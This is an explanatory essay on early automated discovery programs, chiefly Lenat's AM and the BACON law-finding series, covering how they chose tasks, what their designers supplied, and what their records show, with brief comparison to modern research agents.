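# What Automated Discovery Programs from AM to HR Reveal about Autonomous AI Research Agents

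## What are automated discovery programs, and which ones left a record?

An automated discovery program proposes new concepts, conjectures or scientific laws, whereas most software works on a problem that somebody has already posed. Researchers have built such programs since the 1970s, mostly for mathematics and the natural sciences. The best documented are AM and Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford; BACON, which searched tables of numbers for physical laws; and Graffiti and HR, which made mathematical conjectures. Their histories matter again because AI research agents, usually built on a language model, now plan, run and write up research over many steps, and have to make the same kinds of choices.

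In the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. Lenat (1976), in his doctoral thesis, *AM*, pointed out that solving this puzzle is a much better defined job than inventing it, and he wanted to automate the inventing. A problem solver can stop when everyone is across, but AM had no such test. It had no set list of theorems to find and could not succeed or fail in any absolute sense. Lenat wrote that AM went on forever, but explained in a footnote that this meant about 100,000 list cells (units of memory) and a couple of hours of processor time.

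Both kinds of program work by searching, and most of the vocabulary comes from search. DENDRAL, a chemistry program that a Stanford group started in 1965, was built to work out how the atoms in a molecule connect, given the atoms and some measurements. *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993) describes the program's parts. The *search space*, meaning all the candidates the program could in principle consider, was every arrangement of those atoms that obeys the rules of valence (how many bonds each kind of atom can form). The *representation*, the language in which the program wrote candidates down, was a graph with atoms as points and bonds as lines. The early graphs left out three-dimensional shape, so DENDRAL treated mirror-image molecules as identical. A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb that suggests what to try or drop without guaranteeing success, such as "assume that double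 bonds do not break". The *evaluator*, which scores results, ranked candidates by how well they accounted for the measurements.

A discovery program has no goal to aim for, so it also needs a way to choose what to do next. AM kept an *agenda*, a list of candidate tasks in order of priority, and always took the top one. An entry might contain the task "find examples of set union", the reasons for doing it, and a number for their combined strength.

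A discovery program also needs an *interestingness measure*, a formula or model that rates how much an idea deserves further work, because true statements are easy to generate. Hao Wang's Program II produced great numbers of statements in propositional logic in the late 1950s, and *Automated conjecturing in mathematics with TxGraffiti* (2024) identifies filtering such output as a key difficulty for early systems. One of Graffiti's filters, for example, discarded a conjecture about graphs without triangles if the same statement held for all the ordinary graphs in its database, since such a statement has nothing to do with triangles.

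Heuristics matter more in discovery programs than in ordinary search. Haase explained in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that a program that combines only its starting concepts will produce few enough results to list, but the number explodes once it combines its own products. AM began with 115 concepts. One rule that joins any two of them gives 115 × 115, or 13,225, combinations, and a second round over old and new together gives about 178 million, so the program needs a way to choose among them. AM's heuristics also proposed the tasks themselves. In a chess program, the rules of the game define the legal moves and the heuristics prune them, so deleting a heuristic leaves more to search. AM had no list of legal moves, so deleting a heuristic left it with fewer tasks to consider. It could do only what Lenat's rules suggested, directly or through their products.

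### Four decisions

"Autonomous research" is too coarse a label for comparing systems. A researcher makes at least four separate decisions: which question to take up, which experiment to run, how to judge the result, and when to stop. A program may make any one of these without the others. (In mathematics the "experiment" is usually a calculation, such as listing the divisors of the first few hundred numbers and looking for a pattern.)

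The decisions also differ in level. A robot that picks which yeast gene to test next has chosen a question, but somebody else decided that it would study yeast genes. When a system's builders report that it selected its own research direction, it helps to ask who set the options.

### From DENDRAL to the research agents

DENDRAL was a problem solver, included here as an ancestor of the discovery programs. Edward Feigenbaum wanted to study how scientists form hypotheses, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who was involved in NASA's plans to look for life on Mars, offered him the problem of identifying molecules with a mass spectrometer. This instrument breaks molecules apart with electrons and sorts the fragments by mass. DENDRAL turned the fragment data into constraints on which pieces the molecule must or must not contain, generated every structure that met them, predicted how each would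 break up, and ranked the structures by how well the predictions matched the data.

The chemist supplied the question and the data. Lindsay, Feigenbaum, Lederberg and colleagues concede that DENDRAL gave little help in choosing the next experiment, though in principle it could have worked out which further fact would eliminate the most candidates. They also concede that few chemists used the program. It made an important contribution only when it listed between a dozen and a hundred structures. A shorter list usually meant the problem was easy, and a list of a thousand left it unsolved.

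In the early 1970s the same group reversed the task with Meta-DENDRAL, which took molecules of known structure together with their spectra and looked for the rules by which such molecules break. This was discovery in a modest sense, since the theory of mass spectrometry was still developing and a program might add to it. Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg state in *Beyond Heuristic DENDRAL* that they fixed the notation for molecules and the list of basic processes beforehand. They also had to limit the search, because a molecule with *b* bonds offers 2^*b* − 1 ways of breaking one or more of them, which is over a thousand for ten bonds, before counting atoms that migrate from one fragment to another. They allowed only one migration after each break, so the program could not find cases, already known to chemists, in which two or three hydrogen atoms migrate.

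AM (1976) was the first of these programs to have no assigned problem. Lenat gave it elementary ideas about sets, and from these it reached numbers, multiplication and primes. BACON, from the late 1970s, found laws in the form of algebraic equations. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) notes that BACON and related programs depended on data typed in by the experimenter or on simulated experiments. Eurisko, whose main results Lenat published between 1981 and 1983, grew out of AM and could revise its own heuristics. Lenat ran it on several subjects, including chip design and a space-combat game.

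Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti at the University of Houston in the mid-1980s. It conjectures inequalities between numerical properties of graphs. According to DeLaVina's *Some History of the Development of Graffiti*, the user told it which class of graphs to consider, and Fajtlowicz chose which conjectures to announce. Cyrano (1987) was Ken Haase's attempt at MIT to rebuild and repair AM and Eurisko. Simon Colton and colleagues developed HR from the late 1990s, and it formed concepts and conjectures in several branches of pure mathematics.

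All of these programs worked on symbols or stored data, whereas Adam had a laboratory. Ross King's group at Aberystwyth put this "robot scientist" into service at the end of 2005 to study yeast, particularly its "locally orphan" enzymes, which biologists know yeast has but have not matched to a gene. Adam looked up the genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms, searched the yeast genome for similar sequences, and hypothesized that each match encoded the yeast enzyme. It then used a logical model of yeast metabolism to predict that a strain lacking the gene should grow differently when given a certain nutrient. Robotic equipment grew the strain with and without the nutrient, next to normal yeast, and Adam's hypothesis was tested by a statistical analysis of the growth curves. Adam could set up as many as a thousand such experiments a day.

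Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12. The team checked three conclusions by hand, and a literature search found existing evidence for six of the hypotheses, which Adam had treated as open because its database was incomplete. One positive result was probably a mistake. Growth tests with 11 nutrients suggested that a gene encodes the enzyme glutaminase, but the gene also helps regulate metabolism through a kinase, an enzyme that controls other proteins, and this could explain the same growth pattern. Sparkes and colleagues write that Adam's model did not represent kinase control, so Adam did not consider this explanation. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* describes a simple rule for Adam's work on one group of amino acids, which was to choose experiments that kept the total cost down and stop once every orphan enzyme had been matched to its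 gene.

Eve, Adam's successor, searches for drugs. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, describe how it screens a random part of a compound library, retests the hits to remove false positives, and fits a statistical model that predicts a compound's activity from its structure. Eve then chooses its own experiments. It picks compounds in batches of 64, combining high predicted activity with high uncertainty, so that it tests poorly understood parts of the library as well as promising ones.

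People chose the diseases for Eve and built the tests from engineered yeast strains. Each test took about one person-month and $15,000 to build. Eve's best-known finding, that the anti-cancer compound TNP-470 blocks an enzyme of a malaria parasite, came from screening and re-testing about 1,600 existing drugs, without using the model that chooses experiments.

Since 2024, automated discovery programs have included research agents built on language models. These agents can propose a topic, write and run the code for an experiment, assess the outcome and draft a paper. They can therefore make all four decisions, though people often still set the topic and the budget.

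| System | Which question | Which experiment | How to judge | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DENDRAL (from 1965) | Chemist | Chemist | Program, by fit to the spectrum | Program, when no candidates remain |
| Meta-DENDRAL (early 1970s) | Designers | None; stored spectra | Program, by fit to the spectra | Program, when no bonds remain to break |
| AM (1976) | Program | Program (calculations) | Program, by Lenat's rules | No goal; memory or the user ended a run |
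| BACON (late 1970s) | Designers | Limited; supplied or simulated data | Program, by fit to the data | Program, once a law fitted |
| Eurisko (1981–83) | Program, in a field Lenat chose | Program (calculations, simulations) | Program, by rules it could revise | No fixed goal; Lenat ended a run |
| Graffiti (mid-1980s) | User chose the class of graphs | User supplied the graphs | Program's filters, then Fajtlowicz | User |
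| Cyrano (1987) | Program | Program (calculations) | Program, by Haase's criteria | No fixed goal |
| HR (late 1990s) | Program | Program (calculations) | Program, by measures the user could weight | User |
| Adam (2005) | Designers chose the enzymes, program the genes | Program | Program, by statistical test | Program, once each enzyme had a gene |
| Eve (2015) | People | Program, within a library | Program, by tests that people built | People set the number of leads |
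| Research agents (since 2024) | People or agent | Agent | Agent, often with a fixed test | Agent, within a budget |

Every program evaluated its results, nearly always by criteria that people had written. Fewer programs chose their own questions. Before language models, those that did worked mainly in mathematics and simulated worlds, where a bad question wastes some computing time but no laboratory supplies.

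### What survives

The main record of AM is Lenat's thesis. Its appendices list all 242 heuristics he gave the program and include traces of it at work, one of them an unedited excerpt. The code was unavailable for decades, and Lenat said he had kept no copy. In November 2023, a few months after his death, a programmer searched for file names mentioned in the thesis, in a joking passage on how to "steal AM". *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* (White_Flame, 2023) describes how the search led to Lenat's old directories in a public archive of Stanford's AI laboratory. The archive had kept them behind a password while he was alive. It also held the code for Eurisko, which another enthusiast has since run "with almost no changes".

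The AM files do not exactly match the program described in the thesis. According to white-flame's accompanying notes in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, one file is much newer than the others, and Lenat's directory has two files where the thesis names one.

The 1980s version of Graffiti still runs, and DeLaVina used it for the demonstrations in her history. Most of the conjectures Fajtlowicz announced are in the public list *Written on the Wall*. Adam left the most complete record because its software logged everything as it ran. *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"* gives access to formal records of the investigation, which is divided into more than 10,000 research units.

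Most of the accounts, however, come from the people who built the programs. Lenat described AM and Eurisko, DENDRAL's leaders wrote its retrospective, DeLaVina was Fajtlowicz's student and worked on Graffiti with him, and the team behind Adam and Eve wrote the papers on them. There are some outside checks on these accounts. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna published a critique of AM in the early 1980s that Haase called careful and well thought out. Haase also built the first version of Cyrano almost directly from Lenat's descriptions of AM and Eurisko. Stanford still holds Hayes-Roth's three-page assessment of Eurisko, *Revuew of Doug Lenat's EURISKO Project* (1983; the spelling is the library catalogue's).

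The most thorough check was of Graffiti. Brewster, Dinneen and Faber (1995), in *A computational attack on the conjectures of Graffiti*, tested about 200 of its published conjectures against every graph with ten or fewer points, over 12 million in all. More than 40 of the conjectures were false. Six of those failed only for the graph of two points joined by a line, which nobody had put in Graffiti's database.

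## How did AM decide what to work on next?

AM always took the top task on its agenda, and Lenat's rules determined which tasks were added to the agenda and what priority each one received. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat (1983) later described the research he wanted from such rules as a cycle. The program collects examples of a new idea, looks for regularities in them, turns these into conjectures and tests them. It then defines new terms to state the most useful conjectures more briefly, and repeats the cycle with those terms.

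### Concepts and rules

The 115 starting concepts were ones Lenat thought a four-year-old might have. They included equality, sets, lists and bags (which ignore order, like sets, but can hold the same thing twice), as well as operations such as union, insertion and composition (running one operation on the output of another). AM started with no concept of number or proof. Lenat had first wanted a collection from which all of mathematics could follow, but it would not have fit in the computer's memory, so he settled for a small one that seemed reasonable to him.

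AM stored each concept as a record with about 25 slots for its definition, examples, generalizations, conjectures and so on. One slot, called Worth, held a number from 0 to 1000 for the concept's overall value. Most slots began empty, and AM's basic task was to fill in or check one slot of one concept. With a couple of hundred concepts, AM had several thousand possible tasks at any moment. Lenat guessed that typically about six of them would look sensible to a person watching.

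The heuristics had to find those six. Each was an if-then rule that Lenat attached to the most general concept it applied to, so a rule about operations could apply to set union and later to multiplication without anyone rewriting it. The concept "any concept" had 121 rules attached, while set insertion had none. For each task, AM collected the rules attached to the task's concept and to all more general concepts, then ran them until its time or memory allowance ran out.

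A rule could fill a slot, create a concept or propose a task. Lenat (1979), in *AM article for AI Handbook*, gives an example of each:

- To find examples of primes, look through the known examples of numbers.
- If some but not most examples of X are also examples of Y, create a concept for the things that are both.
- If very few examples of X turn up, put "generalize X" on the agenda.

AM also recorded its conjectures as slot entries. For example, it recorded the conjecture that every number has only one prime factorization by changing an operation's listed output from "set" to "set with one member".

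The start of AM's best run shows how one task led to another. AM first tried to find examples of composition, but failed because it had no examples of any operation to work with. That failure led it to look for examples of set union, which also failed because it had no sets to unite. It therefore looked for examples of sets and found about 30. These were so easy to find that AM applied a rule for defining narrower kinds of set, such as sets in which every pair of members stands in some rare relation. Equality was the only nontrivial relation AM had, so the examples it found were the empty set and sets with one member. As a side effect, the Worth of equality rose slightly, which helped AM reach numbers later in the run.

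### The priority formula

A rule that proposed a task also had to supply a reason for it, with a rating from 0 to 1000. Each rule computed the rating with a small formula that Lenat had written by hand. The reasons read like English sentences, but AM could only check whether two were identical, so the same reason in different words counted twice. Any task similar to the last one got an extra reason, "focus of attention", because people watching AM disliked the way it jumped between topics.

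A single formula turned the ratings R₁, R₂ and so on into a priority:

priority = min(1, √(R₁² + R₂² + …) / 1000) × (0.2 × Worth(act) + 0.3 × Worth(slot) + 0.5 × Worth(concept))

The act is the kind of action, such as filling in or checking. Lenat fixed the Worths of acts and slots in advance, while the Worths of concepts changed during a run. He warned that the examples slot should have a higher Worth than the specializations slot, because otherwise AM might keep producing narrower versions of a concept long after nothing satisfied them.

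Lenat's worked example is the task "check the examples of primes", with four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. Their squares sum to 420,000, and the square root of that, about 648, is divided by 1000 to give 0.648. The Worths are 100 for checking, 700 for the examples slot and 800 for primes, so the second factor is (0.2 × 100) + (0.3 × 700) + (0.5 × 800) = 630. The priority is 0.648 × 630, or about 408.

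The reason rated 500 would have given a priority of 315 alone, so the other three added only 93. More reasons could not have raised the task's priority above 630, because the first factor cannot exceed 1. The concept's Worth made a large difference. If primes had had a Worth of 200, the same reasons would have produced a priority of 214.

A task's priority also determined how much time and memory it received. AM divided the priority by roughly ten to get seconds of processor time and by two to get list cells, so a task with a priority of 408 received about 41 seconds and 204 cells. AM shared these among the relevant rules and moved on when either ran out. A poor task therefore wasted less time and memory if its priority was low.

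Lenat called the formula an ad hoc first guess that he kept because it worked. He thought only a few of its general properties mattered. A new reason should raise the priority, and a strong one should raise it more than a weak one. Repeating an old reason should add little or nothing. If two tasks have equally good reasons, the one about the worthier concept should come first. The numbers in the thesis do not always match the formula. One sample task has reasons rated 100, 100 and 200 and a priority of 300, but the formula gives at most 245 for those ratings, whatever the Worths.

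### From equality to number

AM's route to numbers began with a test that almost always failed. In Lenat's example, AM looked for examples of list equality by comparing random pairs of lists, and only 2 of 244 pairs were equal. If AM has spent at least ten seconds on a test that has succeeded at least once but less than once per 20 failures, one of its rules is to propose generalizing the test, since a looser version might be more interesting. The rating for this reason is three times the ratio of failures to successes, here 3 × 242/2 = 363. In the best run, this happened at task 41, partly because earlier work on sets had raised the Worth of equality. The test had by then succeeded 2 times and failed 151 times.

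AM generalized equality by editing its definition, under which two lists were equal if their first members were equal and the rest of the lists were equal. The second condition repeats the test on shorter lists until nothing remains. A rule for loosening such definitions is to drop one of the conditions. Without the first condition, the test no longer compares the lists' members. It removes one item at a time from both lists and succeeds if they run out together, so it now tests whether the lists have the same length.

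AM then applied Canonize, one of its starting concepts. Canonize takes a strict test and a looser one and looks for a way to rewrite objects in a standard form, so that two objects pass the loose test exactly when their rewritten versions pass the strict one. AM found this form by experiment. Turning a set into a list or reordering its members did not change whether it was the same size as something else. Repeated members did make a difference, so the standard form had to be a bag. Which members it had did not matter, so AM replaced each one with the symbol T, turning the list (a, b, c) into the bag (T T T).

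The user renamed these bags "numbers", and AM got arithmetic by restricting its bag operations to them. Joining (T T T) and (T T) gives a bag of five Ts, or 3 + 2 = 5. The overlap of two such bags is the smaller number, and taking one away from the other is subtraction. AM reached multiplication in four separate ways, one of them by repeating addition. When all four gave the same results, its rules gave multiplication a high Worth. AM also defined raising to a power, but found no obvious properties and never developed it.

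Lenat gave AM much of what it needed for this path: a definition of equality with two removable conditions, a rule for removing one of them, the Canonize operation, and a rule that suggested applying Canonize here. He wrote that he had refused to add any heuristic that could help in only one situation, but critics later disputed whether AM's rules were as general as he reported.

Chance also mattered. AM created another version of equality that keeps the first condition and drops the second. Donald Knuth, a computer scientist on Lenat's thesis committee, pointed out that this version could also have led to numbers, by counting how deeply lists are nested. Few of AM's lists contained other lists, so AM hardly explored that version.

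### Primes and their opposites

Under another of Lenat's rules, if an operation sometimes gives an extreme result, AM should create a concept for the inputs that produce it. For set intersection, the extreme result is the empty set, and the rule produced the concept of sets with nothing in common. By then AM had also inverted multiplication to get an operation that lists a number's divisors. It treated the empty set and sets of one, two or three members as extreme, so it created separate concepts for numbers with no divisors, one, two and three. The first had no examples and the second had only the number 1. AM found 24 primes, which have exactly two divisors, and 11 numbers with three.

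The primes, numbers with exactly two divisors, started with a Worth of only 100. AM then picked a number with three divisors, 49, and checked which other concepts it belonged to, finding that it was odd and a perfect square. AM tested the other ten examples, which ruled out "odd" and left "perfect square". The square roots of these numbers all had exactly two divisors, and squaring a number with two divisors always seemed to give one with three. AM put the chance of a coincidence below one in a thousand and raised the Worths of both concepts, to 600 for numbers with two divisors and 700 for numbers with three. The user named the first group "primes" only after this, when AM rated them below their squares.

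In a later task, AM examined the ways of writing 12 as a product: 12 itself, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 2 × 2 × 3. This led to 13 conjectures, two of which held for all 26 numbers it had examples for. One was that a number can always be written as a product of primes only. In the next task, AM found that there was always exactly one such way to write the number, except for 0 and 1, and printed that this conjecture might be very useful.

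The same approach applied to addition gave Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM printed a prediction that it would be "cute but useless". Both verdicts were guesses based on a rule for concepts that AM had defined through the extremes of an operation. Under this rule, the valuable conjectures about such a concept would involve the same operation or its inverse. AM had defined primes through divisors, so the rule favored conjectures that involved multiplication over those that involved addition.

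The rule about extremes also led AM to the opposite of primes, numbers with more divisors than any smaller number. The number 12 has six divisors, and nothing below it has more than four. Lenat disliked AM spending so much time on these "maximally divisible" numbers, because he "knew" that primes were infinitely more valuable. But AM continued because the concept was the converse of one that had already proved interesting, its definition was simple, and its examples were not very common, very rare or very regular.

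When AM factored these numbers into primes, a rough pattern appeared in which the small primes had large exponents and the large primes had exponents of 1. Lenat later gave the example of 735,134,400, which is 2⁶ × 3³ × 5² × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 and has 1,344 divisors. AM had no logarithms and could not take the pattern further. Lenat took it further with help from his colleague Randall Davis and a proof by Knuth. If exponents did not have to be whole numbers, the best exponents would make (exponent + 1) × log(prime) the same for every prime in the product. In Lenat's example, the values range from about 3.9 to 5.7 using natural logarithms.

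Shortly before finishing the thesis, Lenat learned that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915, calling them "highly composite", and had found a very similar relation. As Lenat pointed out, when a program finds an idea that its author already knows, the author may have unconsciously written a path to it into the rules. That explanation is much less plausible here, because Lenat did not know the idea and at first thought it a waste of time.

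### How many of the choices were good?

Lenat counted about 200 new concepts. He judged about 130 defensible, meaning that a mathematician might have considered them, and about two dozen of those significant. The remaining 60 or 70 were worthless. They included the set of even primes, which has one member, and an operation that checks whether two things are equal and then inserts the answer, true or false, into a third.

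Lenat counted two moments when AM's reasoning was better than his own, and about twenty times as many "moments of stupid misdirection", such as repeatedly composing Compose with itself. One of the two was its work on maximally divisible numbers. The other came when Lenat gave AM some geometry and it applied Goldbach's conjecture to angles. The sum of two angles, each measuring 0, 1 or a prime number of degrees, can come within one degree of any angle up to 180 degrees. Lenat admitted that this was "esoteric at best".

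AM spent little effort on its worthless concepts, which received an average of 1.5 tasks each, about half as many as the good ones, and ended with much lower Worths. Lenat took this as a sign that AM judged its concepts well, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because he wrote the rules that set the Worths and also decided which concepts were good. It does show that the Worths could reproduce his judgments after AM had briefly examined each concept. They were less useful for avoiding worthless concepts in advance, since AM had to create and examine those concepts before their Worths could fall behind.

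### What happened when Lenat changed the numbers?

Lenat began a series of experiments on AM while writing the thesis, at first as a break from the writing. He describes the results mostly in words, with few measurements.

The first tested the starting Worths, which ranged from 100 to 600. Lenat set all 115 to 200, the average, and ran AM as usual. It made the same major discoveries in the same order, but each took about three times as long. AM wandered between productive stretches, particularly early on, and behaved normally once it had found a promising line of work. By the end of a long run of about a thousand tasks, many Worths had returned to nearly their usual values. AM normally ran out of memory after about 200 tasks, so a threefold delay could easily have kept it from reaching some of its later discoveries within that limit.

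Lenat then fixed every concept's Worth at 200 for the whole run, including the Worth of new concepts. This time the delay grew during the run, to about a factor of five. AM worked in short bursts and then jumped to something unrelated, because it had no lasting record of which concepts had done well. The starting values mattered much less than AM's ability to change them.

To test random choice, Lenat made AM pick any one of the top 20 or so tasks instead of the first. Major discoveries took about three times as much processor time, less than the tenfold slowdown he had thought possible. The slowdown was limited because many good tasks were among the top 20 and because low-priority tasks got little time, which cut the average allowance from 30 seconds to 15. Alternating between the top task and a random one roughly halved AM's speed, but Lenat wrote that this "totally destroys its credibility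 as a rational researcher" to a person watching. Much of what people took for intelligence in AM was the sensible order of its tasks, which mattered less for its results.

In the harshest version, Lenat had AM choose at random from the whole agenda, which grew to about 500 tasks. He also set the starting Worths to 200 and stopped AM from discarding low-priority tasks. AM became at least a hundred times slower. Comparing this with the top-20 test suggests that the numbers were more useful for keeping AM away from hopeless tasks than for ranking the good ones. However, Lenat made all three changes at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

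In another experiment, Lenat replaced the priority formula with a count of reasons, giving each task 100 points per reason. He had privately expected little difference, but AM never did whole classes of useful work, such as checking examples, because those tasks rarely had more than one or two reasons. Tasks with several poor reasons rose to the top. So the ratings inside the rules carried information, even if the exact formula for combining them did not matter much.

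The rule that led from equality to numbers had a cutoff of one success per 20 failures. Lenat also reported that this cutoff could be set anywhere from one in 100 to one in four with virtually no effect. This is hard to check, because he credits the finding to his third experiment, but his account of that experiment deals only with counting reasons. And with a cutoff of one in 100, the rule would not have applied to the 2 successes and 151 failures in his best run.

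Removing a concept did more lasting damage than any of the milder changes to AM's numerical settings. After Lenat removed equality, AM never rediscovered it and never reached the concept of numbers. It produced "large quantities of boring results" about different kinds of lists and sets. When Lenat added the concept of the Cartesian product (all the pairs that take one member from each of two sets), AM found multiplication by a new route, gave it an even higher Worth than usual and spent longer on it. Lenat concluded that AM might be more specialized than he had expected, with only one or two main lines of development open to it.

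The last experiment tested whether the heuristics worked outside sets and numbers. In about two days, Lenat added about twenty concepts from plane geometry, such as point, line, angle and triangle, and equality for each, but no new heuristics. AM then defined parallel lines and congruent and similar triangles. It also kept rediscovering a relation between two triangles that share an angle and have parallel sides opposite it. The relation has no common name, and Lenat called it "timberline".

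Lenat wrote that AM was almost as productive in geometry as in its original field, but "doomed to failure" at proposing plausible geometric conjectures because it could not draw a diagram. AM found parallel lines and both kinds of triangle by loosening a strict definition of equality, which was also its first step towards numbers. The experiment is good evidence that this strategy carries over to a new field, and weaker evidence that the other heuristics do.

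Moderate changes to the numbers affected how long AM took and how sensible it looked, while the starting concepts affected what it could find at all. But AM could run out of memory, so a delay could also keep it from finding something. In one session AM dropped the numbers that are the sum of two primes in exactly one way, having found nothing about them. When Lenat repeated the session and told AM to keep going, it found that the odd ones are exactly the numbers you get by adding 2 to an odd prime.

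Lenat never systematically tested the heuristics, which produced both the tasks and the ratings. Many of them were intertwined in the code, each trial would have taken an hour or two of processor time, and he expected to learn little from the tests.

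## How did BACON find laws, and what was chosen for it?

BACON's users gave it a question for each run, whereas AM had to find its own. They named some quantities, such as the pressure and volume of a gas, and the program looked for an equation linking them. Pat Langley began the series in the late 1970s and developed it with Gary Bradshaw, Jan Zytkow and Herbert Simon, who thought that scientists make discoveries with the same mental processes that people use to solve puzzles. The fullest account of the six versions is the team's 1987 book, *Scientific Discovery*.

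### From distances and periods to Kepler's law

For a pair of quantities, BACON had three main rules, which Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, state roughly as follows:

- If a quantity keeps nearly the same value, propose that it always has that value.
- If X rises as Y rises, compute the ratio X/Y.
- If X rises as Y falls, compute the product XY.

BACON treated computed quantities like measured ones, so it could take products of ratios, ratios of products and so on. It also checked whether two quantities were linearly related.

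Under Kepler's third law, the square of a planet's period (the time it takes to go around the Sun) is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (Simon, Langley and Bradshaw, 1981) shows how BACON.4 found this law from the distances and periods of six planets, with distances in multiples of Earth's distance and periods in days.

| Planet | D | P | D/P (× 10³) | D²/P (× 10³) | D³/P² (× 10⁶) |
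|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 87.96 | 4.401 | 1.704 | 7.50 |
| Venus | 0.722 | 224.23 | 3.222 | 2.328 | 7.50 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 365.26 | 2.738 | 2.738 | 7.50 |
| Mars | 1.525 | 687.58 | 2.218 | 3.382 | 7.50 |
| Jupiter | 5.209 | 4,340.49 | 1.200 | 6.250 | 7.50 |
| Saturn | 9.543 | 10,765.27 | 0.887 | 8.460 | 7.50 |

Distance (D) and period (P) rise together, so BACON divided D by P. The ratio D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplied the two and got D²/P. Since D²/P rises as D/P falls, BACON multiplied those two and got D³/P², which is constant.

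Simon and colleagues describe these as data that Kepler "might have" gathered, but they are too clean for that. With the unrounded figures, D³/P² is 7.5000 for every planet except Earth, where it is 7.4956. Somebody very probably calculated the other five rows from the law. This makes little difference, because the constant still varies by only about 0.2% with ordinary modern figures for five planets, so BACON's rules would have found the law anyway.

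### Laws with more than two quantities

BACON.4 found laws with more variables by changing one quantity at a time and treating the results as new data. For a gas, it first varied the pressure *p* while keeping the amount *n* at 1 and the temperature *T* at 300, and found that pressure times volume, *pV*, was always 2,496. At each of the other temperatures, *pV* was constant at a different value. BACON compared these values with the temperatures and found that *pV/T* was always 8.32 when *n* was 1. It then varied the amount as well and found that *pV/nT* was always 8.32, which is the ideal gas law.

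Some of the things BACON varied had names but no numbers. In one experiment, two blocks were joined by a stretched spring and released, and BACON received their accelerations. There were five blocks, A to E, and BACON had no data on their masses. With A as the first block of the pair, the ratios of the accelerations for B, C, D and E were 1.20, 0.80, 1.60 and 1.80. BACON stored these as a new property of the four blocks. At this point, the property was only a new name for the ratios. BACON then used B as the first block. The ratios for C, D and E were now 0.667, 1.33 and 1.50, and dividing each by the block's stored number gave 0.833 every time. The first set of ratios had not guaranteed this result. The stored numbers were the blocks' masses, in multiples of A's mass.

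In BACON, such a number is called an *intrinsic property*. BACON found specific heat (the heat needed to warm a given mass of a substance by one degree) in much the same way. BACON also had a rule for finding common divisors. Given the values 0.0446, 0.715 and 0.625 for hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, it divided them by the smallest and got 1, 16 and 14, the atomic weights relative to hydrogen.

Intrinsic properties are the best evidence that BACON did more than rearrange the columns it received, since it arrived at mass without being given a column for it. But its users had told it that the blocks were interchangeable, so it could reuse a number found for a block in second place when that block came first.

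### What did the users choose?

In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter argued that BACON had skipped the hard part of discovery, which is working out how to represent a messy situation. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them, while BACON got two columns of data, both relevant. The three accused BACON's developers of unintended hindsight and wrote that the program works only in a world of "hand-picked, pre-structured data" (quoted by Harkness in *Salient Sentence Summary*).

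The details of the runs mostly support them. BACON.4's users listed the quantities it could vary and the values to try, and it worked through every combination without adapting to what it found. The order in which it varied the quantities also mattered. Under Black's law, the final temperature of two mixed liquids is the average of their starting temperatures, weighted by mass and specific heat. In the published runs, BACON always varied the temperatures first, which produces straight lines. Langley and Zytkow show that it would have missed the law if it had started with a mass instead. For example, mixing one unit of water at 20° with *M* units at 40° gives a final temperature of 20(1 + 2*M*)/(1 + *M*), a formula that BACON's rules could not find.

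For the law of refraction, the users also chose the form of the data. When light passes from one medium into another, the sines of its angles of incidence and refraction have a constant ratio. BACON.4 had no rules for trigonometry, so its users gave it the sines. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, objects that supplying the sines gave the discovery away. The input table he reproduces cannot have come from measurements of real angles, because three of the nine values in one column of sines are above 1, the maximum for a sine.

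Heeffer then looked at the data people actually had. For many centuries the main authority was a set of tables by Ptolemy. His eight figures for light entering water fit the formula *r* = 0.825*i* − 0.0025*i*² exactly, where *i* is the angle in air and *r* the angle in water, both in degrees. They fit exactly because somebody had smoothed them so that each step is half a degree smaller than the last. An early version of BACON.5 could fit curves of this kind, so given Ptolemy's table, it should have found a simple but wrong law that matched every row.

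Heeffer's criticism of the Kepler run is weaker. The first version, BACON.1, used three invented planets with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27. Heeffer points out that *P* = (11/60)*D*² + (17/12)*D* − 6/10 fits them equally well, and concludes that the rules were set up to find Kepler's law. But that formula has three adjustable numbers, so it can fit any three planets, while Kepler's law has only one. A fourth planet at a distance of 16 would distinguish the two, since its period would be 64 by Kepler's law and 69 by Heeffer's formula.

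*Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* (Bradshaw, Langley and Simon, 1983) provides better evidence for his suspicion. It reports that the team debugged the early versions of BACON mainly on data for Kepler's law, Ohm's law and the law of refraction, so the program's success on those three is weak evidence that its rules were general. Black's law is a fairer test, because the team had not built the program with it in mind.

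The users also set a tolerance, because real measurements are never exactly constant. BACON treated a quantity as constant if no value differed from the average by more than a chosen percentage. Schaffer (1993), in *Bivariate Scientific Function Finding in a Sampled, Real-Data Testbed*, found that the team had used a different percentage for each of three real data sets, always just high enough for BACON to reach the historical law. In Ohm's data the relevant values differed from the average by up to 14.1%, so BACON would have missed his law with a limit of 10%. A scientist who doesn't yet know the law can't set the tolerance this way.

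### How much was left for the program to do?

Simon and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They wrote that neither BACON nor AM designed experiments or invented instruments, and that neither had discovered anything new to science. They accepted that until such a program made a new discovery, a critic could say its programmers had put the knowledge in. They knew of no formal way to test that charge, but they had looked for tailor-made assumptions in both programs and judged the programs "reasonably free" of them.

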